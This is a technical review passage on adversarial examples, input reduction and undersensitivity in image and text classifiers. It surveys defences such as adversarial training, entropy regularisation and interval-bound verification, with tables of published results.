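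Their results with mixed designs suggest that this happened. Each row of the next table uses pixels chosen by one network, and the last three columns give the accuracy of new networks trained on those pixels.

| Pixels chosen by | Its accuracy on whole images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
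| VGG16 | 93.69% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |

A new network's accuracy depends mostly on which network chose the pixels and hardly at all on its own architecture. A ResNet20 scored 94.88% when given only the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 had chosen, but 92.52% when given whole images. Removing 95% of an image can't make its content more informative, so the choice of pixels probably passed on the ResNet18's answers. Carter and colleagues instead interpret these results as evidence that the patterns are valid whatever the architecture.

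The ImageNet results support the same conclusion. Inception v3 ranked the right class first more often with chosen pixels than with random ones, but had it among its top five guesses slightly less often (83.73% of the time compared with 85.36%). One would expect this if the chosen pixels reveal another network's first choice but little about the alternatives.

Random pixels can't leak the class through their positions, because the positions have nothing to do with it. The random-pixel results therefore show that a small part of an image contains a lot of information about its class. They don't show that using this information is unreasonable, since a random tenth of an ImageNet picture is about 8,900 pixels scattered over the whole scene, which amounts to a coarse copy of it.

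Retraining is also weaker evidence about the original network than it may seem, because a retrained network's accuracy measures what is left in the picture, whether or not the original network used it. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, examined the use of retraining to grade heatmaps, where a heatmap scores well if a new network does badly when trained without the highlighted pixels. Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This seems to be because a blurred heatmap removes pixels in clumps, which destroys more of the picture. On bird photographs, a new network's accuracy was 70.99% when half the pixels were removed at random, but 28.15% when half were removed in a single random rectangle.

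Rong and colleagues propose hiding the mask by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that a network can't easily distinguish filled pixels from original ones. With ordinary masking, their rankings of heatmap methods when they removed the most important pixels first were almost uncorrelated with the rankings when they removed the least important first (−0.01). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Repeating Carter and colleagues' experiment this way would help to show how much of the 92.49% comes from the positions of the pixels.

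### Both failures in one linear classifier

A linear classifier is simple enough to show how both failures can arise. It multiplies each feature by a weight to get that feature's contribution, then adds up the contributions to get a logit. The answer is "yes" if the logit is positive and "no" otherwise.

Suppose there are 1,000 features, all with values of 0.2 or −0.2 and weights of 0.05 or −0.05. Each contributes either +0.01 or −0.01. For one input, 600 contributions are positive and 400 are negative, so the logit is

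600 × 0.01 − 400 × 0.01 = 2

and the confidence in "yes" is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88.

An adversarial attack can shift every feature by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the logit. Each shift lowers it by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but a thousand of them together lower it by 5. The logit becomes −3, and the answer changes to "no" with confidence 0.95. Any such shift larger than 0.04 per feature would flip the answer. Random shifts of 0.1 mostly cancel and typically move the logit by only about 0.16.

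Input reduction first deletes the features that count against the answer. Deleting all 400 raises the logit to 6 and the confidence to 0.998. The search can then delete 400 of the positive features, which brings the logit back to 2. The remaining fifth of the input gives the same answer with the same confidence as the whole input. If the search only has to preserve the answer, it can continue until one feature is left, with a logit of 0.01.

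Both searches work by changing a sum of many weak contributions. The attack shifts them all in the same direction, while the reduction deletes those that lower the total. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed both adversarial and rubbish examples to the surprisingly linear behaviour of neural networks, and Feng and colleagues later cited this argument to explain their reduced questions.

The classifier's behaviour is unreasonable only if the right answer depends on something that the shifts and deletions affect differently from this sum, such as the shape of an object. If the right answer depends on the sum itself, the answer should change when the sum changes sign.

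### Overconfidence

Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence. Ordinary training does nothing to make a model uncertain about a fragment of an input. Late in training, a model can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident, without getting more answers right.

If that late stage were the cause, input reduction should stop earlier on a less trained model. Feng and colleagues saved their SQuAD model after every pass through the training data and ran input reduction on each version. The early versions gave similar results to the final one, so overfitting late in training can't be the main explanation. They conclude that the training objective has to change.

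Overconfidence makes the failures look worse but doesn't cause them, as the linear classifier shows. Doubling every weight raises the logit from 2 to 4 and the confidence from 0.88 to 0.98, but a shift of just over 0.04 still flips the answer, and the same fifth of the input still gives as much confidence as the whole.

This is also why calibration doesn't help much. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's logits by one number, which changes none of its answers. With only two classes, the words also keep their order of importance, so input reduction returns exactly the same remnants. Feng and colleagues point out that a correction based on the average can't remove overconfidence on particular inputs. The sufficient subsets that Carter and colleagues found did grow after calibration, but only because their search stops at a fixed confidence.

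### Shortcuts and non-robust features

A model may also respond to the wrong things because they predict the right answer in a dataset. A pattern that does this without being relevant to the task is called a dataset shortcut. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, which were there because dermatologists already suspected cancer. The clues in SNLI's hypotheses are also shortcuts.

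Unlike overconfidence, shortcuts explain why a model prefers one particular answer on a fragment. They also explain why a test set fails to reveal the problem, since its examples usually contain the same shortcuts as the training data. The strongest evidence for shortcuts here comes from the bug detectors. Suneja and colleagues' three networks treat code as a picture, a sequence and a graph respectively, yet on the synthetic datasets they largely agreed on which programs kept their bug after reduction. The overlap was 91% on s-bAbI and 96.9% on Juliet, but 49.3% on GitHub. Suneja and colleagues suspect that all three networks had learned the same quirks of the artificial code, and that real code has fewer such quirks. Carter and colleagues' retraining results would be equally strong evidence if they could rule out leakage.

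Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial examples come from non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. The features of the linear classifier are an example. Together they may predict the label well on ordinary inputs, but shifting them by half their size is more than enough to change the answer.

Shortcuts can be robust to small perturbations, and non-robust features can predict labels in more than one dataset. A faint change to the pixels can't remove a ruler from a photograph, so a classifier that relies on rulers can resist small perturbations and still misdiagnose patients. Making a model resistant to small changes removes its reliance on non-robust features but can leave shortcuts in place, which helps to explain why Carter and colleagues' adversarially trained network still classified images from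 meaningless subsets of pixels.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

The account based on non-robust features describes which patterns a network uses, but not how it stores them. Several recent papers try to explain the storage by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer has two numbers to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart, and read a feature's strength by measuring how far the layer's output points in that direction. The directions aren't perpendicular, so raising one feature by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can therefore weaken the evidence for a cat by slightly raising an unrelated feature.

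Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this interference may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the primary one. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed the robustness, and training for robustness changed the superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they tested only whether training for robustness changed the superposition, and found that it did. They did not test whether reducing superposition in a real network would make it robust.

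Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) make a more limited claim in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Using synthetic data with controlled superposition, they show that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable. They present this as an addition to explanations based on the data or the architecture. They also use it to explain why attacks transfer between models. If two networks pack their features together in similar ways, the same perturbation should cause similar interference in both.

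*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this work to non-robust features. It proposes that adversarial training removes those features from a network, which then has fewer features to represent and needs less superposition. The removed features did have more interference on average than those that remained. The remaining features tended to form pairs pointing in opposite directions, which minimises interference between features.

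These accounts are about small perturbations, and they leave rubbish examples aside. A geometric account from March 2026 covers both. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with confidence above 0.9. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence is high enough. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill, using

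d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d is k.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images it confidently assigns to one class fill about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, while real photographs of that class fill about 10 by the same measure. For an ImageNet network, the confidently classified images fill over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and real photographs fill roughly 20. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, the figures were equally high for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

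On this account, rubbish examples exist because the set contains vast numbers of images that no person would put in the class, and adversarial examples exist because the set fills nearly all of the space and so comes close to every image, including photographs of other things. If this is right, networks whose sets have fewer dimensions should be more robust. Salvatore and colleagues found this correlation across 18 networks, although even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than the set of real photographs.

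However, the account explains less than it first appears to. Random noise already fills all 3,072 dimensions, so samples that start as noise will still have a high measured dimension if the gradient only has to change them slightly. The measurement may then mostly confirm that a short step takes almost any noise image into any class, which is close to the fact that needs explaining.

The supporting calculation also gives larger distances than those in real attacks. Salvatore and colleagues model the set as an ellipsoid and calculate its expected squared distance from a random point. This distance falls from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one that fills the space. But attacks can usually change each brightness value by no more than 8/255, which allows a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The model explains why the set gets closer as its dimensions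 increase, but not why it is as close as attacks on real photographs show.

Gorton and Lewis write that researchers still don't agree on the basic mechanism. The four explanations (the linear sum, non-robust features, superposition and high dimension) don't strictly exclude one another, since a network that adds up many weak, overlapping features could fit them all. The evidence for the newer explanations comes from images and artificial data, so they don't yet explain why a reading model would answer a question consisting only of the word "did".

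## Training on the inputs that were found

After a search finds inputs on which a model fails, the model can be trained on them, but each input needs a target answer. For an adversarial perturbation, the target is the answer that was right before the change. For a question with a swapped name, it is usually "NoAnswer". A fragment such as "did" has no right answer, so the target is equal probability for every possible answer. Training on perturbations makes a model respond less to changes in its input, whereas training on altered questions makes it respond more, so fixing one failure may worsen the other.

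### Training against an attack

Adversarial training uses inputs found by attacking the model as it learns. Mądry and colleagues express it as one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the perturbation. The inner problem is the attacker's, which is to find the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer problem is ordinary training, except that it minimises the loss on the attacked images. One update works like this:

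1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget, then run projected gradient descent against the current weights.
3. Give each attacked image the label of the original.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of 2/255 each, with the total perturbation limited to 8/255. Each attack step takes a forward and a backward pass, so a training update requires about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

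Step 4 treats the attacked images as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum of the loss. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

The linear classifier with 1,000 weak features, from the discussion of causes, shows how training on adversarial inputs changes a model. Suppose that all the training examples resemble the one described there. A feature with weight w then adds 0.2w to the right answer's logit 60% of the time and subtracts 0.2w the other 40%, an average contribution of 0.04w. An attack that can shift each feature by 0.1 subtracts 0.1w. Under attack, every weak feature therefore lowers the right answer's logit on average, and training pushes its weight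 towards zero. If the attack could shift each feature by only 0.02, the features would still raise that logit on average, and training would keep them.

The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method and allowed large perturbations, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that method produces but had no resistance to multi-step attacks. The network also has to be large. Some small networks gave every image the same class when trained against the stronger attack, although they could learn the task from ordinary images.

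Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The large CIFAR-10 network got 95.2% of them right after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The protection can drop sharply when attacks exceed the budget used in training. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, and it was 92% accurate under attacks of that size but 7% accurate under attacks of size 0.4.

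### Teaching uncertainty about fragments

Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on every training example and then trained the model further to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum runs over the ordinary examples x and rewards a high probability for the right answer. The second runs over the reduced inputs x̃. H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. With three possible labels, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, while an even split has the maximum, 1.10. λ sets how much the reduced inputs count, and was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. Training alternated between two batches of ordinary examples and two of reduced ones.

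This is called entropy regularisation. Feng and colleagues then reran input reduction on the new models and repeated their tests with people. The SNLI figures for people are averages over the three labels.

| | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score on ordinary inputs | 77.41 → 78.03 | 85.71 → 85.72 | 61.61 → 61.54 |
| Mean length of reduced inputs, in words | 2.27 → 4.97 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 2.30 → 2.87 |
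| People's score on reduced inputs | 31.72 → 51.61 | 46.97 → 48.92 | 40.60 → 51.85 |
| People preferring them to random deletions | 53.70% → 62.75% | 47.61% → 55.49% | 61.60% → 61.88% |

Before the extra training, the question about Tesla's spending shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its answer was 0.91. After the training, it shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", and the confidence was 0.52. A question about whom the Broncos beat had shrunk to "Who the defeat the" before the training. Afterward it shrank only to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game", which a person can answer.

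People's higher scores aren't proof that the models now keep better words, because longer remnants are easier to answer whatever words they contain. The preference test is fairer because it compares versions of the same length. Scores on that test rose by about nine points on SQuAD and eight on SNLI but hardly at all on VQA, so people's improvement on VQA may come mostly from length. Even on SQuAD, people scored 51.61 on the new remnants, compared with 80.58 on the full questions, so many remnants still left out something people needed.

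Feng and colleagues also trained models to be uncertain about inputs shortened to the same lengths by deleting words at random. This did not make the reduced inputs any longer, probably because a random fragment seldom contains the words that trigger a confident answer, so the training leaves the effect of those words intact.

### Teaching a model to reject scrambled text

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar made sentences meaningless in nine ways, such as sorting the words alphabetically or replacing the least important half with random words. They then compared three ways of making RoBERTa classify the results as invalid. The simplest was to calibrate the model and reject any input on which its confidence fell below a threshold. The second was to apply entropy regularisation to the scrambled text before setting the threshold. The third was to add an "invalid"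 label and train the model on scrambled examples with that label.

Each cell of the table gives accuracy on ordinary inputs, followed by the share of scrambled inputs that the model rejected.

| Task | Accuracy before | Threshold only | Entropy and threshold | "Invalid" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 87.31 | 83.40, 57.95 | 86.11, 89.22 | 85.44, 97.10 |
| SNLI | 90.87 | 88.01, 54.68 | 89.65, 93.54 | 90.88, 98.41 |
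| Duplicate questions | 90.70 | 90.25, 29.20 | 90.29, 88.72 | 90.08, 95.24 |
| Film reviews | 94.04 | 90.37, 35.79 | 92.66, 95.41 | 92.78, 96.35 |

The threshold fails because the untrained model is nearly as confident on scrambled text as on real sentences. Three standard calibration methods all lowered the calibration error on MultiNLI but didn't fix this. The model still gave its original answer to about 80% of the hypotheses whose words had been shuffled.

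The "invalid" label works best overall, but accuracy fell by 1.9 points on MultiNLI and 1.3 on film reviews, despite the abstract's claim that it works "without a drop in performance". It is also doubtful that the model processes ordinary sentences differently afterwards. Gupta and colleagues found that a model trained only on shuffled film reviews classified 91.97% of normal ones correctly, so the task requires little attention to word order. A model could learn to detect shuffled text separately and still classify real reviews by their vocabulary.

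### Defending against altered questions

For questions with swapped names, Welbl and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

L_total = L(Ω) + λ · L(Ω′)

Ω is the ordinary training data, and Ω′ is a set of altered questions whose target is "NoAnswer". Data augmentation fills Ω′ by swapping names at random. Adversarial training searches for swaps that raise the current model's probability for the old answer, and adds only those that succeed. Both methods were tested on SQuAD2.0 and on NewsQA, which has questions about news articles.

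| | Ordinary training | Random swaps | Searched swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0, attack succeeds | 54.7% | 18.9% | 28.3% |
| SQuAD2.0, attack succeeds with new names | 51.7% | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| SQuAD2.0, exact answers, answerable questions | 70.1% | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| SQuAD2.0, correct refusals, unanswerable questions | 76.0% | 80.7% | 77.1% |
| NewsQA, attack succeeds | 37.3% | 20.8% | 29.1% |

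Random swaps defended better than adversarial training, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues found with deletions. Welbl and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may have overfitted to the attacks it found. A related explanation is that random swaps showed the model more of the original pool of names. When the attack drew its replacements from names that were absent from training, the advantage of random swaps shrank from 9.4 points to 3.1, so much of it seems to come from this wider exposure. The attack also tries names at random before choosing the best, so random swaps resemble the ones it will use. Unlike a random deletion, a random name swap usually produces a complete question with a clear target.

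The model trained on random swaps also declined to answer more often, which lowered its score on answerable SQuAD2.0 questions by four points. A model that declines readily is harder to attack, because the attack works only if the model stays confident in an old answer. But this can't be the whole explanation. On NewsQA, it was adversarial training that made the model decline more, raising correct refusals from 61.6% to 67.1%, yet random swaps still gave the better defence.

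Training with random swaps also improved BERT's F1 on tests that involve no swapped names. The score rose from 66.0 to 70.3 on Jia and Liang's AddSent paragraphs, which contain a misleading sentence, and from 74.9 to 76.5 on the version with one approved sentence chosen at random. AddSent builds its sentence by changing names and other words in the question, so a model that has learned to detect a changed name should be misled less often.

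Welbl and colleagues also trained models on data with a deliberate shortcut. Every training paragraph contained only one expression of the right type, such as one number for a "How many" question, so a model could succeed by picking out the number and ignoring the rest of the question. The test paragraphs contained several expressions of that type. As a control, they trained other models on a mixture of both kinds of paragraph.

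| Answer type | With the shortcut | Shortcut plus altered questions | Mixed paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

The figures are F1 scores. Training on unanswerable questions recovered roughly a quarter to a third of the drop. The model learns from such questions that a number in the paragraph isn't always the answer, but it learned far more from better paragraphs.

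### Ensembles and missing pixels

Carter and colleagues tried two remedies for image classifiers that rely on tiny subsets of pixels, neither of which uses the subsets as training examples. One was an ensemble, which averaged the logits of five networks that differed only in their random starting values. The pixels that are enough for one network are rarely enough for another, so a small subset is unlikely to produce high confidence in all five. Suppose a subset gives the right class a logit lead of 8 in one network and a deficit of 0.5 in each of the other four. The average lead is 1.2, so with two classes the confidence falls from above 0.999 in the first network to 0.77 in the ensemble.

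Input dropout sets a random 20% of pixels to zero in both training and testing, so that a network can't depend on any particular pixel. Carter and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on versions with noise, blur and other damage.

| Network | Ordinary images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 75.08% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet18s | 96.07% | 77.00% |
| ResNet18 with input dropout | 94.15% | 80.35% |

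Both remedies made the sufficient subsets larger. Carter and colleagues count this as progress because people had classified larger subsets more accurately, although they didn't test people on subsets from the improved models. They recommend both remedies where mistakes have serious consequences, but don't consider them a substitute for training data without misleading patterns.

### When robustness to small changes goes too far

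Adversarial training aims to make a model keep its answer for every change within the budget, including changes that alter the right answer. Tramèr and colleagues show that no single budget prevents both this failure and errors on larger changes that leave the right answer the same. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that moves an image x into another class. Because simple distances don't match human perception, another image can be further than ε* from x and still belong to the same class as x. If the training budget is ε* or less, the training doesn't cover that image, and the model may misclassify it. If the budget is larger than ε*, a model that meets its training goal must give the old answer to an image whose class has changed.

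To find such images on MNIST, they refined the search that lines up another digit with the original and copies over some of the differences. The program groups the differing pixels into clusters and tries every combination of clusters. It then picks the most convincing result by using an image generator to score how plausible each picture is as the new digit, which avoids asking a person each time. This last stage halves the number of changed pixels. When the limit is on brightness changes, the program instead blends the original towards the other digit as far as the limit allows.

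An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit. With brightness changes of up to 0.4, the program succeeded on 37 of 100 images. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand, and 88% of those made at the 0.4 limit succeeded. The limit is therefore far too large for MNIST, and the program often failed to find changes within it that would have worked.

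Tramèr and colleagues then measured how often classifiers agreed with people on images whose digit had changed. Binary-ABS is a defence that does not use adversarial training.

| Classifier | A few pixels changed | Brightness, up to 0.3 | Brightness, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, brightness limit of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ₂ limit of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
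| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended network did best in every column. The brightness columns have small samples, because the program changed the digit in relatively few images, but the differences are large. In further tests, agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, and even a network trained with a budget below 0.1 did worse than one with no defence. The undersensitivity also extended to changes larger than the training budget, but the robustness did not. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 was only 6% accurate under an ordinary attack of 0.3, yet it was more likely than the undefended network to miss a real change of that size.

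A network can be provably robust and still disagree with people about altered images. One network was proven to give the original label for at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the images edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the chance level for ten digits. The proof was correct, but it assumed that no change of that size could alter the right answer.

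### Features that are too robust

A network can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still score well on the test set, partly because the test set contains few such near-neighbours. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so even a much larger collection of them might not include a 3 that is a few pixels away from a 5. The network also needs a pattern that predicts the label and survives large perturbations, which Tramèr and colleagues call an overly robust feature. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, and it survives brightness changes of 0.4, but it isn't what makes the digit an 8.

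They illustrate this with an artificial task in which the right answer is the sign of a number x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. Another number, x₂, is always 1 or −1. In general, the two have the same sign only slightly more than half the time. But the people who collected the dataset removed unusual cases, so the signs match in about 95% of the remaining cases.

Suppose we train a classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.99. It can't use x₁, because a change of just over 0.5 reverses its sign. It can use x₂, and will be about 95% accurate on the test set, even under attack. But if an attacker changes x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1, the classifier gives the same output even though the right answer has changed. The task also contains many weak features, like those of the linear classifier above, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way becomes oversensitive by using them. Both classifiers fail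 because they rely on patterns that predict the label in the dataset but don't determine it.

If the designers know that x₂ is irrelevant, they can randomise it in the training data, so that only x₁ predicts the answer. Tramèr and colleagues similarly rotated and shifted each MNIST digit at random before attacking it. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but with large perturbation budgets they still did worse than an undefended network.

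Undersensitivity can also survive adversarial training when the budget is small. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 to adversarially train the network that Carter and colleagues found relying on meaningless pixels. Masking most of a picture changes its pixels by far more than that, so the training didn't cover such changes. However, Carter and colleagues give only example images and don't compare the sizes of the pixel subsets with those of ordinary networks.

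### Training against both failures in text

Chen and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in classifiers of sentence pairs. They attacked each model with synonyms, which should not change its answer, and with antonyms, which should usually change it. One defence, SAFER, replaces words with random synonyms throughout training. Another, A2T, is more conventional adversarial training. The table gives the success rates of the two attacks on MultiNLI, so lower is better.

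| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.63% | 57.48% | 30.86% | 55.86% |
| A2T | 21.67% | 56.51% | 19.78% | 56.84% |
| SAFER | 10.61% | 63.33% | 10.00% | 67.15% |
| Balanced (triplet version) | 25.70% | 34.25% | 27.54% | 33.02% |

SAFER made the models much more resistant to synonyms but clearly more vulnerable to antonyms. The evidence for a trade-off with A2T is weak. The antonym attack's success rate changed by about one percentage point, in opposite directions for the two models. On a dataset of duplicate questions, A2T reduced the rate for BERT from 44.94% to 36.27%. Under a different attack, which adds or removes a negation, SAFER produced a trade-off on the duplicate questions but no significant one on MultiNLI.

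SAFER's synonym list may be part of the problem. It groups words with similar embeddings, and antonyms often have similar embeddings because people use them in similar sentences. If "good" and "bad" are listed as synonyms, the training teaches a model to ignore the change that the antonym attack makes.

The method that Chen and colleagues propose, Balanced Adversarial Training, uses both kinds of altered sentence. Let d be the distance between the model's internal representations of two inputs, x_s a version of x with synonyms, and x_a a version with an antonym. The triplet version adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

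max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

The penalty is zero only when the antonym version is at least the margin m further from the original than the synonym version is. Chen and colleagues set m to 1. If the synonym version is at distance 0.1 and the antonym version at 0.3, the penalty is 0.8. If training changes those distances to 0.05 and 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.15.

This made both attacks less successful than after ordinary training and did not reduce BERT's accuracy. But it gave much less protection against synonyms than SAFER, so the trade-off is milder but still there. The results against antonyms probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat, because the antonyms used in training and in the attack come from the same dictionary. The penalty also pushes an antonym version away when the right answer hasn't changed, as with the bad weather that still calls for outdoor activities, and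 the resulting mistake would register as an improvement in the attack's success rate.

### How robust image classifiers have become

At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the network from Mądry and colleagues has 44% accuracy under AutoAttack. Larger networks and extra training images from image generators have since raised the best results, and in 2024 *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues) reached 74%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 75% by modifying networks after training, and reached 62% on ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255. The CIFAR-10 results are still far below the accuracy of ordinary classifiers on unaltered images, which is close to 100%.

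Computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. Their curves level off at about 90%, and they judge it impractical to get far beyond 74% by scaling up.

They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under attack would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer show the class on their label. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this problem to reach natural images once networks became robust enough. They cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and changes of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. If this already happens at 8/255, 100% is the wrong target for the standard test, because a network that reached it would be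 giving the old label to images that now show something else.

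## Proving that no such input exists

When a search finds no failure, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. A premise of 30 words has about a billion reduced versions, and a beam search of width ten runs the model on roughly 300 of them. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, cover all of them with a proof that costs little more than an ordinary run of the model. (This paper shares its first author with the one on swapped names, but the task and the method are different.)

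### A rule about deletions

A proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen. Welbl and colleagues require that deleting words never makes a model more confident in its answer. If ŷ is the answer to the original input x, then

P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x)

must hold for every x′ that deletion can produce. They tested the rule on SNLI and MultiNLI, deleting words from the premise and leaving the hypothesis alone.

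Ordinary models break this rule easily. Given the premise "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" and the hypothesis "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy", a model predicted entailment with 86.4% confidence. Deleting some of the premise raised the confidence to 91.9%. For a fifth of the SNLI test set, beam search could delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the confidence.

### Interval bound propagation

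The proof uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network's computation with a lower and an upper limit that hold for every reduced input. The limits on a list of numbers together form a box.

Welbl and colleagues applied it to the decomposable attention model, a fairly small network. For each hypothesis word, this model computes a weighted average of the premise words' vectors, giving more weight to words that match. It does the same in the other direction for each premise word. A feed-forward network G turns each word and its average into a new vector, and the model adds up these vectors for each sentence. A second feed-forward network, H, computes the logits from the two sums. The proof follows the same path:

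1. Bound the averages of premise words. Deletion changes the weights, but they still add up to 1, so each coordinate of an average lies between the smallest and largest values among the words. If three words have 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4 in some coordinate, the limits are −0.4 and 0.9.
2. Pass these limits through G. If a unit computes 2a − b + 1, where a is between 0 and 1 and b between 1 and 3, its value is between −2 and 2. The activation function that follows is increasing, so the program applies it to both ends. Adding up the results gives limits on the hypothesis sum.
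3. Bound the premise sum. Deleting one premise word doesn't change the vectors that G produces for the others, and all their entries are positive. If three words contribute 0.5, 0.2 and 1.0 to a coordinate, the full sum is 1.7. With at least one word gone and one left, it is between 0.2 and 1.5.
4. Pass both sets of limits through H to get limits on the logits.
5. Combine the highest possible logit for ŷ with the lowest possible logits for the other answers. If these are 3, 0.5 and 0, the probability of ŷ can't exceed 0.88.
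6. Compare this figure with the original confidence. If that was 0.90, the rule holds for every deletion. If it was 0.86, the result is undecided.

The proof depends on the upper limit in step 3 excluding the complete premise. If the box contained the original input, the highest possible probability could never be below the original confidence.

A result can be undecided even when the model obeys the rule, because the box also contains combinations that no reduced input produces. Interval arithmetic treats every number as if it varied independently. Suppose two units always output the same number, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the computed limits are −1 and 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

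### Training a model that a program can verify

The limits take little enough computation to use during training. Welbl and colleagues added a penalty whenever the upper limit on the right answer's probability exceeded the model's confidence on the full input. They began by allowing one word to be deleted and gradually raised the maximum to 48.

They compared this with ordinary training, random deletions, entropy regularisation and two kinds of adversarial training, one using the worst of 512 random reductions and the other using the worst reduction that beam search found. In the table, verified accuracy is the share of test examples that the model answers correctly and for which the proof succeeds. The "beam" columns give the share that it answers correctly and for which beam search finds no violation. All figures are percentages.

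| Training | SNLI accuracy | SNLI verified | SNLI beam | MultiNLI accuracy | MultiNLI verified | MultiNLI beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.22 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 60.00 | 7.77 | 8.77 |
| Random deletions | 76.37 | 5.09 | 6.27 | 62.02 | 1.93 | 4.26 |
| Adversarial, random search | 76.89 | 1.79 | 4.16 | 61.89 | 2.60 | 5.04 |
| Adversarial, beam search | 76.09 | 5.48 | 23.76 | 58.74 | 0.45 | 7.44 |
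| Entropy regularisation | 77.32 | 5.82 | 6.28 | 60.74 | 8.83 | 9.47 |
| Interval bounds | 75.51 | 18.36 | 19.26 | 44.95 | 17.44 | 19.07 |

Training with interval bounds gave by far the highest verified accuracy on both datasets. It lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two points on SNLI, but by 15 points on MultiNLI. The resulting MultiNLI model is only about 12 points better than guessing among three labels, so its guarantee has little practical value.

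The true share of examples that obey the rule lies between the verified and beam columns. For the model trained with interval bounds on SNLI, the two columns differ by less than a percentage point. For the model trained against beam search, the verified share is 5.48% and the beam share is 23.76%, so either the search misses many violations or the proof fails on many examples that obey the rule.

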